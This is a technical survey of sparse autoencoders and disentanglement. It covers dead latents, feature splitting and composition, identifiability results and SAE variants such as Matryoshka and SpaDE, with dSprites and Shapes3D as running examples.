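An SAE usually takes another network's activations as input, whereas a beta-VAE takes pixels and has several nonlinear layers on each side of its latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes running a language model on text, recording the activations at one point inside it, and training the SAE to reconstruct them. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) does the same for images, training a TopK SAE on the outputs of a frozen vision model.

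The distinction matters because a linear decoder cannot draw a shape in different places by combining a "shape" pattern with a "position" pattern. Consider a strip of four pixels that shows either a dot, one pixel wide, or a bar, two pixels wide, on the left or the right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Dot | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| Bar | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 |

Suppose an SAE has one latent for "bar" and one for "right". When both are zero, the decoder must produce a dot on the left, 1 0 0 0. The "bar" latent then has to add 0 1 0 0, and the "right" latent has to add −1 0 1 0. With both active, the sum is 0 1 1 0, which puts the bar in the middle of the strip.

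No other pair of patterns would work, because replacing the dot with the bar changes the second pixel when the shape is on the left and the fourth when it is on the right. If shape and position contributed separate terms, the replacement would change the same pixels in both positions. A nonlinear decoder can produce the different changes because the effect of its "bar" latent can depend on the value of its "right" latent.

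An SAE could still reconstruct the strips perfectly by using one latent for each of the four pictures, or one for each pixel. With one latent per pixel, the latents for the first and third pixels track position, but "bar" is divided between the other two. In dSprites, which has three shapes and 1,024 positions, one latent per combination of shape and position would require 3,072 latents for a single scale and orientation. Olshausen and Field's dictionaries have the same limitation, because the same edge in two places produces two different pixel patterns.

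Training the SAE on a network's activations can remove this obstacle. Suppose this host network represents the dot on the left as a vector h, changing the dot to a bar adds a vector u in either position, and moving the shape to the right adds a vector v for either shape. The four activations are then h, h + u, h + v and h + u + v, and two latents are enough to represent shape and position separately. The host network has already performed the nonlinear computation, so the SAE only has to find u and v.

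An SAE's score on a model's activations therefore depends partly on what that model has learned. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) uses SAEs on an unusual host model, a VAE applied to dSprites and Shapes3D. One SAE has 8,192 latents and reads a layer of 4,096 activations. Another has 20 latents and reads the VAE's own 10 latents, so it can recover only what the VAE has already encoded. Other host models may have learned from human labels or from far more images than the benchmark contains, whereas a beta-VAE trained on the benchmark has neither advantage. An SAE trained directly on pixels is at a disadvantage instead, because its decoder is too simple for the task.

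### Dead latents and feature splitting

Making a dictionary larger doesn't always add useful entries. A latent that stops activating contributes nothing to the reconstruction. With ReLU, it also receives no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, so it usually stays inactive. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their tests were dead. They also note that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE were alive.

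*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives an example of how training can get stuck. Two features occur separately, and the SAE has two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. One latent responds to both features and always produces an equal mixture of them, while the other is dead. Giving each feature its own latent would eliminate the error, but the gradient at this point is zero, so training doesn't move towards that solution.

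Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead latents to match inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues start training with encoder weights that mirror the decoder's. They also add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses a version of this auxiliary loss.

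Some dead latents may be harmless. In Conjecture's experiments with planted features, dead latents almost never appeared unless the dictionary was larger than the set of planted features. An SAE with thousands of latents might have more than it needs for a dataset with six factors.

Surplus latents can also divide up a feature that a smaller dictionary represents with a single latent, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to base64 strings that encoded ordinary text, and their dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the network contains many very specific features, often in clusters of similar ones, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. If so, the "correct"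 dictionary size matters less than it might seem, because a larger dictionary gives a more detailed view of the same features.

### Why sparsity can reward combinations

Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, suggests instead that splitting occurs because the L1 penalty can reward a latent for representing a common combination of features, even when the network represents those features separately. Splitting would then be a product of the SAE's training and might reveal little about the network.

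Till's example has three latents and three features, two common ones that often occur together and one rare one. Suppose the features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 whenever they are present. If each feature has its own latent, the common pair incurs a penalty of 2λ when both are present. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs a value of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. The SAE can then use one latent for each common feature alone and one for the two together, leaving none for the rare feature.

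With λ = 0.1, and allowing for shrinkage, this lowers the loss by 0.056 each time the pair occurs and raises it by 0.90 each time the third feature occurs, so the combination gives a lower loss overall if the pair is more than about 16 times as common as the third feature. A larger dictionary has room for the third feature, but Till argues that training may use that room for more combinations instead, such as the first two features in different proportions. Similarly, latents that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing might each combine a feature for the word with a feature for the subject.

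One commenter doubted that a one-layer encoder could compute such a code, because an input containing only the first feature also points partly towards the combination. Another replied with weights and biases that work. If x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two features, for instance, the latents

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

pick out the first feature alone, the second alone and the pair. This solution relies on features that are either absent or at full strength. If the first feature had a strength of 2 and the second were absent, the latent for the pair would become active by mistake, so the argument is weaker for features whose strength varies.

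Another commenter had trained an SAE on artificial data with perpendicular features and found that none of its latents matched an individual feature. The commenter cautioned that this showed only that the problem is possible, not that it occurs in large models. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) tested the idea in two dimensions. A reader pointed out that the intended features of one dataset were not the directions that best described it, and the criticism was accepted in a reply.

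Till proposed an extra penalty on dictionary entries that point in similar directions. A commenter who tried it on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents reported that the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active latents. The test didn't establish whether the new latents were closer to the network's features.

The most general reply was that reconstruction and sparsity both stop being useful objectives if the dictionary is large enough. With unlimited latents, an SAE could assign one to every possible input and reconstruct everything perfectly without revealing any structure. Gao and colleagues make the same point about an infinitely wide TopK SAE with k = 1, so replacing the L1 penalty fixes shrinkage but doesn't remove the reward for combining features. The commenter thought that some excess splitting was tolerable in practice, because researchers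 can still trace what the pieces do. Till largely agreed but repeated that the SAE might miss rare features altogether.

Rendered datasets are an extreme case because every image has a value for every factor. Each Shapes3D scene has one of 10 floor hues and one of 10 wall hues. Even if the host network gives each hue its own direction, an SAE can represent the hues with either 20 latents, one per hue, with two active for each image, or 100 latents, one per floor-wall pair, with one active for each image. Both codes reconstruct the hues perfectly, but the second is sparser, and none of its latents represents a floor hue or a wall hue by itself.

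In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) use the term feature composition for cases where a single latent represents a combination, such as "red triangle". They distinguish it from feature absorption, in which a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific one covers. In one of their SAEs, a latent for female names and pronouns did not activate on "Lily" because another latent covered that name.

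Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, addresses both problems by putting the latents in a fixed order. The first group must reconstruct the input by itself, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions, so the early latents have to be widely useful. One test used planted features, some of which appeared only alongside a more general "parent". An ordinary SAE's parent latent switched off whenever a more specific one was active, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed on. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and fewer similar dictionary entries than standard ones, but their reconstructions were slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that Matryoshka SAEs may still learn different features from one training run to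 the next.

In the Shapes3D example, a first group of 20 latents, with two active at a time, is too small to cover all 100 pairs of hues, so it would work best if it represented the hues separately. The later latents could still learn pairs.

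## When the true factors can be recovered at all

A method could train on unlimited images, reach the lowest possible loss and still return the wrong latents, because other latents might explain the same images equally well. Researchers call a model identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one answer, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the latents. Independence between factors is not enough to make a model identifiable. Sparsity can be enough, but the known conditions are strict, and the dSprites and Shapes3D datasets break several of them.

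### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues prove that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors z with a probability density. Infinitely many invertible functions f turn z into new variables f(z) that have the same distribution as z, even though each new variable changes with every original factor almost everywhere.

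The simplest case has two independent factors, u and v, that both follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2.

The joint density of u and v is (1/2π) exp(−(u² + v²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating (u, v) to (a, b) preserves areas and distances, so a² + b² = u² + v². Therefore a and b have the same joint density and are also independent standard normal variables.

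Suppose a graphics program g renders an image from u and v. Another program could start from a and b, compute u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2, and then run g. The two programs produce the same images with the same probabilities. But raising u by 1 with v fixed raises both a and b by 0.71, so a code that perfectly separates u and v completely mixes a and b. A method that receives only images has no way to distinguish the two programs, so it must fail to recover the factors of at least one.

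The theorem also covers uniform factors, even though their joint distribution isn't round like that of normal factors. For example, an object's horizontal and vertical positions can each be written as a fraction of its range. An encoder could convert each fraction to the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. An object at (0.84, 0.50) would then have the code (0.76, 0.76). Moving it vertically to (0.84, 0.84) would change the code to (0.92, 0.50), so both latents would change. If the two positions are uniform and independent, the two latents are too.

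The theorem doesn't apply to factors that take finitely many values, like those of dSprites and Shapes3D, but a similar construction works for them. Suppose the floor hues h and the wall hues w in Shapes3D are numbered from 0 to 9, and two latents are defined as the last digits of h + w and h + 2w. Each pair of hues gives a different pair of digits, so the latents are uniform and independent. Changing the floor hue changes both latents. Changing the wall hue does too, unless its number changes by 5.

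A neural network seems very unlikely to learn a code like that, which is the kind of assumption the theorem requires. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs a model biased towards certain solutions and data for which those solutions are right, not that it is hopeless in practice. The diagonal encoder of a beta-VAE provides such a bias, but not a dependable one. In their large experiment, the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

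### How sparsity singles out the axes

Suppose instead that u and v are usually zero and are never both non-zero. The data then form a cross, not a round cloud. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the point (2, 0) into (1.41, 1.41), which has two non-zero coordinates. Only the original axes give every point at most one non-zero coordinate. In the round cloud, almost every point has two non-zero coordinates whichever axes we choose, so counting them gives no reason to prefer any particular axes.

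Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, show when this argument extends to a dictionary, including one with more directions than the data have dimensions. They assume that each data point is a weighted sum of at most k of the dictionary's m directions. The dictionary is then unique up to order and scale if no two codes with at most k active entries produce the same data point, and if the data include enough examples of every set of k directions. The first condition is equivalent to any 2k of the directions being linearly independent. When both conditions hold, any method that rebuilds the data exactly from m directions, with at most k active at a time, has found the original dictionary.

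The previous section's example of three directions 120 degrees apart shows why. If only one direction is active at a time (k = 1), every data point lies on one of three lines through the origin. Any other dictionary that represents each point with one direction must have a direction along each line. If it has only three directions, it has exactly one along each line, so it is the original dictionary up to order and scale.

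The argument fails if two directions can be active at once. The horizontal and vertical axes can then rebuild every point in the plane, so there is no reason to prefer the original three directions. The linear independence condition also fails, because it would require four independent directions in two dimensions. The result also applies only to rival dictionaries with the same number of directions, so it doesn't rule out a larger one with one latent per combination, like the 100 latents for pairs of hues described earlier.

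The amount of data needed can be very large. For random codes, Hillar and Sommer's guarantee uses k + 1 examples of each possible set of k active directions, or about two million examples for 20 directions with 10 active. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) covers the easier case in which the dictionary has no more directions than the data have dimensions. Its bound grows as r³/(r − k)² for r directions, which is 80 in the same example, up to a constant factor.

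The arrangement of the data also matters. With three directions in three dimensions and two active at a time, every data point lies on one of three planes. Nine points, three on each plane, can be arranged so that two different dictionaries fit them perfectly. But if the planes hold four, three and two points in suitable positions, only one dictionary fits. No two of the four points lie on the same line through the origin, so any other plane can contain at most one of them. Three other planes therefore could not cover all four, and the dictionary must include the plane that contains them. The same reasoning with the two remaining planes identifies the plane with three points, and the last two points determine the third plane. Random data very rarely fall into the ambiguous arrangement.

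### Which conditions dSprites and Shapes3D violate

All these results assume that a data point is a sum of fixed directions. Raw pixels violate that assumption, as the strips with dots and bars showed, but the activations of a host network might satisfy it. Whether the remaining conditions hold then depends on how the network represents the factors.

If the activations have one direction per factor, the code isn't sparse, because every image has a value for every factor. Cohen and Gillis require at least one zero in every code, but these codes generally have none. Linear independent component analysis, an older method, can instead undo a linear mixture of independent factors as long as they are not normally distributed. The factors in these datasets are independent and uniform, so this method would have better theoretical support than an SAE on such activations.

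If the network instead has a direction for each value of each factor, dSprites needs 113 directions with 5 active, and Shapes3D needs 57 with 6 active. These codes are sparse, but they violate the condition that every set of directions must occur, because, for example, a wall never has two hues at once. Of the roughly 36 million sets of six directions in Shapes3D, only 480,000 occur, each in a single image.

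If each hue always contributes its direction at the same strength, adding any vector c to all ten floor directions and subtracting it from all ten wall directions leaves the activations unchanged. The two changes cancel because every image contains one floor hue and one wall hue. The latents still track individual hues, but the data do not determine which direction belongs to each hue.

### What sparse autoencoders can recover

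Even when the answer is unique, training may not find it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a simplified version of one SAE training method finds the right directions under suitable conditions. The full method adjusts each latent's bias so that the latent activates on a chosen fraction of inputs. In the simplified version, the biases are fixed, the true directions are random and the latents learn almost independently of one another.

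Besides sparse codes and nearly perpendicular directions, the proof requires that features rarely occur together. If an input contains one feature, the probability that it also contains any other given feature must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In a test with 256 planted features in 48 dimensions, three active at a time, recovery fell sharply as this probability approached the threshold of 0.06.

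The rendered datasets contain every combination of factor values, which makes results easier to interpret but also makes the features co-occur far too often for this proof to apply. With one feature per factor value, dSprites has 113 features and a threshold of 1/√113 ≈ 0.09, whereas a third of its images at any given position show a heart. In Shapes3D, the threshold is 0.13, and a quarter of the images with any given wall hue show any given shape. These comparisons are rough because the theorem describes very large n, but the gaps are wide.

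Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude more pessimistically, in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse. They analyse an SAE that has no biases or L1 penalty and whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They derive an optimal solution in which the SAE has learned exactly the right directions but its latents can still have the wrong values.

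In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features again have directions 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each latent's value is the strength of its own feature minus half the strength of each of the others, which gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3. ReLU sets the negative value to 0, so two of the three features are lost. If only one feature is present, nothing interferes with it and the SAE recovers it exactly. In the limit of extreme sparsity, almost every non-empty input has just one feature, and Cui and colleagues prove that the correct solution is then optimal.

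Part of this failure is not specific to SAEs. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce the same point as 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and no method could tell from the point alone which set produced it. A thorough search for a sparse code would probably return the second set. The SAE's answer of 0.3, 0 and 0 is worse, and the additional error comes from its one-step encoder.

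The derivation also has a gap. The solution is not optimal for every SAE with at least as many latents as there are features, although Cui and colleagues state that it is. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild every point in the plane perfectly, which the three correct directions cannot do when several features are present. An SAE that reconstructs its inputs perfectly may therefore have learned nothing about the features. The missing penalty matters here, because limiting the SAE to one active latent would favour the correct directions again on inputs with a single feature.

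As a remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions that seem to mix many features. When they tested this on the language model Pythia-160M, another language model became 3.8 percentage points more accurate, on average, at predicting a latent's activity from a written description. This is evidence that the latents became easier to describe, but it doesn't show that they matched true features.

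The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chen, Sheen and colleagues prove that training can find the right directions. The failures Cui and colleagues describe are in the latents' values, and occur even when the directions are right. Researchers rely on these values when they compare latents with known factors.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) makes the same distinction between directions and codes. It defines an SAE as identifiable if separate training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to the order and sign of the latents. Identifiability does not guarantee that an SAE recovers the true features, because two runs could agree on the wrong ones. But it is a prerequisite, and researchers can test it without knowing the true features.

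Nelson and colleagues first prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For example, if a dictionary has four directions in one plane and two may be active, a point in that plane can be coded with either the first pair or the second. Both codes are equally sparse and give the same reconstruction.

Nelson and colleagues then prove that both the dictionary and the codes are nearly identifiable if the reconstruction error is small and several other conditions hold. Directions that occur in the data together, or in two different inputs, must be close to perpendicular. The sets of active latents must be varied enough that no two latents always occur together. The strengths of the latents must also vary within each set. When they checked the argument with the proof assistant Lean, they found that their original version of this last condition was too weak, and they strengthened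 it. The hues of fixed strength also violate this condition. If the strengths varied independently, adding c to the floor directions and subtracting it from the wall directions would no longer cancel.

The proposed SAE modifies a TopK SAE by allowing negative latents, adding a penalty that pushes directions used together towards being perpendicular, and, in one version, refining the code over five steps. The table gives the overlap between the latents that two runs activate on the same input, after matching the runs' dictionaries. An overlap of 1 means that both runs activate the same latents.

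| Data | TopK | Negative values allowed | Penalty added | Five-step encoder added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features, random directions | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Planted features, clustered directions | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| DINOv2 (vision) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

The gains on planted features are large, but the test favoured the new design. The planted features could be positive or negative, and an ordinary TopK SAE needs two latents to represent both signs of a feature, so 4,096 latents were too few for the 4,096 features. On real activations, the five-step encoder gave the best reconstructions but the least stable codes, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training. Even the best version for each real model left a good deal of disagreement between runs.

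### Can a classifier do the first half of the work?

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They combine two bodies of theory to argue that a network trained to classify images recovers the factors up to a linear map, and that sparse coding can then undo that map. To illustrate, they add a vision model's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum is close to the model's activations for a picture of both, whereas adding the pixels would give only a blurry mixture.

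The first step relies on a theorem from Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. They treat an image's factors as a point z on a sphere. Each class c has a central point v_c, and the probability of z within the class is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), so images cluster around the centre of their class. If classes c and d are equally common, the log-odds that an image belongs to c and not d are

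κ (v_c − v_d)·z.

A classifier that applies a linear layer with weights w_c to its activations f(x) assigns log-odds of β (w_c − w_d)·f(x) to class c over class d. At the lowest possible loss, the classifier's probabilities are correct, so these log-odds equal the true log-odds for every pair of classes. With enough classes in enough different directions, these equations imply that f(x) is a linear function of z. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the class labels provide information that the images alone do not.

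Reizinger and colleagues tested the idea on the rendered datasets. They trained networks to recognise an object's category, then fitted linear predictors of other factors to the activations. On Shapes3D, the correlation between predicted and true object size was 0.99 using a convolutional network's activations and 0.21 using raw pixels. For position in dSprites, the activations gave 0.99, but raw pixels already gave 0.92. They left out factors that wrap around, such as orientation in dSprites, because a network may have to represent these on a curve.

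The theorem doesn't explain these strong correlations. It applies only if every factor matters for the classification, but position in dSprites is independent of shape, so a perfect shape classifier could discard it. Three shapes are also too few classes to determine five factors. Networks seem to keep more information in linear form than the theorem requires. A linear predictor can combine all the activations, so its success doesn't show whether any single SAE latent would match the factor.

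The second step assumes that the factors are sparse. If at most K of N features are active, compressed sensing can recover them from a number of dimensions that grows as K log(N/K). For the 57 values in Shapes3D with six active, this is about 14, up to a constant factor, so a layer with hundreds of dimensions should be large enough. A bigger problem is that the two steps make different assumptions. The first theorem assumes dense factors spread around a sphere, which looks the same after any rotation, so sparse coding would have no preferred axes to find. The theorem also assumes as many activations as factors, which excludes superposition.

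Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches and add that an SAE's simple encoder cannot recover sparse codes as well as the theory allows. Their argument is best read as a research programme whose two halves each have some support but have not yet been connected.

### Sparse activations and sparse dependence

So far, sparsity has meant that few latents are active on each image. It can also mean that each latent affects only a few outputs, however often it is active. Floor hue in Shapes3D is present in every image but changes only the pixels that show the floor. Conversely, an SAE latent may be active on one input in a thousand and then change every dimension of the reconstruction.

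Sparse dependence can break the rotational symmetry even when the factors are normally distributed. Suppose u sets the brightness of the floor and v that of an object, as in the earlier example of a linear VAE. After a rotation, the latents a and b each affect both the floor and the object. The images have the same distribution, but the decoder needs four connections between latents and regions instead of two. A method that penalizes connections would select u and v. Penalizing the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of the latents' effects on the image, applies the same idea.

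Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, turn this idea into a sparse VAE with a proof of identifiability. For each output, the decoder has a learned mask that selects which latents may influence it, and a prior pushes most of the mask's entries towards zero. In a model of film ratings, for example, each film's ratings would depend on only a few genres.

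The proof relies on anchor features, which are outputs that depend on a single factor. Every factor must have at least two anchors that respond to it in the same way. Under some further conditions, two anchors for the same factor vary together more closely than either does with any other output, so the anchors can be identified from the covariances in the data. Each pair then provides a noisy measurement of one factor, unmixed with the others. This determines the factors up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each. The factors don't have to be independent, but each one's variance must exceed its covariance with any other. If every news article about sport also discussed politics, this approach could not separate the two topics.

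Moran and colleagues compared their model with a beta-VAE on artificial data with two factors and seven outputs:

z₁, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₂, 5z₂, 6 sin(z₂), 7z₁z₂,

plus noise. The first two outputs are anchors for z₁, and the fourth and fifth are anchors for z₂, although they match the formal requirement only after rescaling. In an example with a correlation of 0.6 between the factors, the sparse VAE started with five latents, switched off three and recovered both factors. An ordinary VAE recovered z₂ fairly well but not z₁.

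They then varied the correlation from 0 to 0.8, with 25 datasets at each level, and measured how exclusively each latent related to one factor. The sparse VAE scored higher than the ordinary VAE at every level, though its scores declined once the correlation passed 0.4. Beta-VAE scored about the same as the ordinary VAE, so raising the penalty on the code did not help.

The comparison also included variational sparse coding, a VAE that encourages sparse activations. It did worse than the ordinary VAE. Moran and colleagues think this is probably because both factors are present in every data point, and only their effects on the outputs are sparse. dSprites and Shapes3D also have factors that are always present, so an SAE could face the same difficulty there.

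The sparse VAE is not a ready solution for images, however. Moran and colleagues designed it for tables, in which each column has a fixed meaning, and they say this assumption is unreasonable for pixels. Almost any pixel near the middle of a dSprites image can be black or white depending on all five factors, so it cannot be an anchor. Shapes3D may come closer, because a pixel in a bottom corner probably shows the floor in every image and could be an anchor for the floor's hue. The object's shape and scale have no such pixels, since any pixel that reveals them also depends on the object's hue. The method would also be slow, because it runs the decoder once for each output, or 4,096 times for each dSprites image.

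## Continuous factors and factors absent from some images

Disentanglement researchers usually aim for a code with one latent per factor. Such a code needs all six latents for every Shapes3D image, because every image has a value for each of the six factors. Most of the models in *Multiple Invertible and Partial-Equivariant Function for Latent Vector Transformation to Enhance Disentanglement* (2025) have six latents for this dataset.

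Such a code is not sparse, and shifting each latent so that its factor's lowest value becomes zero would make it only slightly sparser. A hue latent would then be inactive for one image in ten and the shape latent for one in four, but on average about 5.3 of the six latents would still be active per image.

### One latent for each factor value

The natural sparse alternative, described earlier for hues, gives every value of every factor its own latent.

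| Dataset | Latents | Active for each image | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 10 + 10 + 10 + 8 + 4 + 15 = 57 | 6 | 10.5% |
| dSprites | 3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32 = 113 | 5 | 4.4% |

This code determines every factor exactly, but it discards the order of the values. The latents for the third and fourth scales differ as much as those for the smallest and largest. Whether the ten floor latents count as recovering floor hue depends on how a score treats a factor that is spread across many latents.

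The 57-latent code activates a smaller proportion of its latents than the six-latent code, but it still activates six per image. An SAE's sparsity penalty depends only on the active latents, so the penalty alone doesn't favor the 57-latent code.

An SAE can need several latents to represent scale because its decoder is linear. As one latent's value changes, its contribution to the reconstruction moves along a straight line. One latent is therefore enough for all eight scales if the host network arranges them along a line. If the network arranges them along a curve, or gives each scale its own direction, the SAE needs more than one.

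A single latent can't represent a cyclic factor, such as orientation in dSprites, both smoothly and unambiguously. If the latent changed smoothly as a heart made a full turn, it would have to return to its starting value, passing through the values in between at least twice, so different orientations would share a value. Avoiding this requires a sudden jump at some angle. Beta-VAE has the same difficulty, since its nonlinear encoder and decoder don't remove this constraint.

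### How SAEs divide up a circle

Two latents could describe a circle, one for each coordinate of its plane, if they could be positive or negative. Latents in an ordinary SAE cannot be negative, so the equivalent code has four, pointing right, left, up and down. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) tested whether SAEs use more than four. They trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, with an L1 penalty. Larger SAEs had slightly lower losses, and each of their latents was active on a shorter arc. They call this tiling, and found that the loss could keep falling until the SAE used dozens of latents for the circle.

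The L1 penalty explains why extra latents help. Suppose n directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the code rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest directions. The two values then add up, on average, to

tan(π/n) / (π/n),

which is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. The reconstruction is perfect in each case, so only the penalty falls. With more than four latents, a one-layer encoder can only approximate this code, so a trained SAE won't save exactly these amounts.

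Michaud and colleagues worry that an SAE might spend its latents on finer and finer tiles for a common feature and miss rare ones. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents finds grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

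A dictionary ten times as large would find only five times as many features if α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, both within the range of the rough estimates. In one simulation, where the most common feature could be tiled with any number of latents and every other feature needed only one, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

They don't know whether this happens in real networks, and their experiments give some reason to doubt it. When the points varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably because a ReLU latent needs a threshold to limit its activity to a short arc, and the length of that arc depends on the radius. For example, a latent that becomes active when an input extends more than 0.7 along its direction covers about 46 degrees on either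 side at radius 1 and about 70 degrees at radius 2, but is never active at radius 0.5. The four latents pointing right, left, up and down need no threshold, so they work at every radius.

JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way. Michaud and colleagues did not report this test for TopK, which compares latents with each other and so depends less on the radius. In a host network for Shapes3D, the radius might well vary for object hue, because hue could affect the activations less when the object is small. Rare features are less of a concern in these datasets, because even the least common factor values, the 40 orientations in dSprites, each occur in one in 40 images.

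### Recovering a factor with a group of latents

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish tiling from capture in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that a curve or surface lies in. The four latents with no threshold come close to this. In the intermediate case, which they call dilution, many overlapping latents respond to the same curve and no small group of them is enough to rebuild it.

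One study planted 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and tori, in a 128-dimensional space and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on sparse sums of points from these shapes. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents (k = 4). With fewer, they broke the shapes up, and with more, they diluted them.

SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B mostly diluted the shapes they represented. Bhalla and colleagues gave the model sentences that varied in one respect, such as a temperature, a day of the week or the code for a colour. The activations for colours formed a curved surface with hue running around it. The researchers then selected latents one at a time, to reconstruct each shape as well as possible. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of selected latents had reached the number of dimensions in the shape's space. When the sentences varied by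 year, many SAEs had some latents that responded to the final digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, and others that responded to the decade.

Someone who inspected only a final-digit latent would get a poor idea of how the model represents time, though the group of latents may still represent it well. Individual latents differed a lot between SAEs, but whole groups of latents gave very similar positions to points on the same shape. An SAE could therefore represent hue reliably even if none of its latents did so alone.

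Latents for neighbouring parts of a curve don't necessarily have similar decoder directions, and in Bhalla and colleagues' tests, comparing directions failed to identify such groups. The researchers had more success fitting an Ising model to the latents' activity. The model estimates whether activity in one latent makes activity in another more or less likely, given all the others. Without labels, this method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias.

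The 57-latent code should suit this method unusually well. Any two floor-hue latents are never active together, while a floor-hue latent and a wall-hue latent are active together in exactly one image in 100, as expected for independent factors. Grouping latents that are never active together would therefore sort them into the six factors. Real SAEs are harder to sort because many of their latents respond to a mixture of things. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround.

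### Which arrangements each type of SAE can detect

The activation rule also limits which factor values a latent can single out. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) study each latent's receptive field, the set of inputs that activate it. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent activates only if it is among the k largest, so its receptive field depends on the other latents and consists of wedges that spread out from a point.

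Whether an SAE can have one latent per value depends on how the values are arranged and on the activation function. If eight scales lie along a straight line, no flat boundary separates the fourth from both the third and the fifth, so a ReLU SAE cannot have a latent for the fourth scale alone. If ten hues lie on a circle, a flat boundary can separate any one of them from the other nine. A TopK SAE can single out a middle scale if the line misses the origin, because the scales then lie in different directions from the origin.

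Hindupur and colleagues tested the limits of flat boundaries with six clusters of points in a plane. The clusters were spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, at distances alternating between 1 and 3. The three outer clusters form a triangle with the inner ones inside it, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer one. They scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that fall on the right cluster) with recall (the share of the cluster that activates the latent). Even an ideal half-plane would have a precision of about one half on an inner cluster, so its F1 would be about 0.67.

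ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. SpaDE, an SAE that Hindupur and colleagues designed for such cases, reached 1 on both.

SpaDE gives each latent a prototype, which is a point in the input space, and measures the input's squared distance from every prototype. It converts these distances into weights that sum to 1, setting the weights of distant prototypes to exactly zero. With its scaling parameter at 1, squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2 give weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while distances of 0.1, 1.5 and 2 give 1, 0 and 0. The number of active latents can therefore vary between inputs, and a latent's receptive field can be a small region around its prototype.

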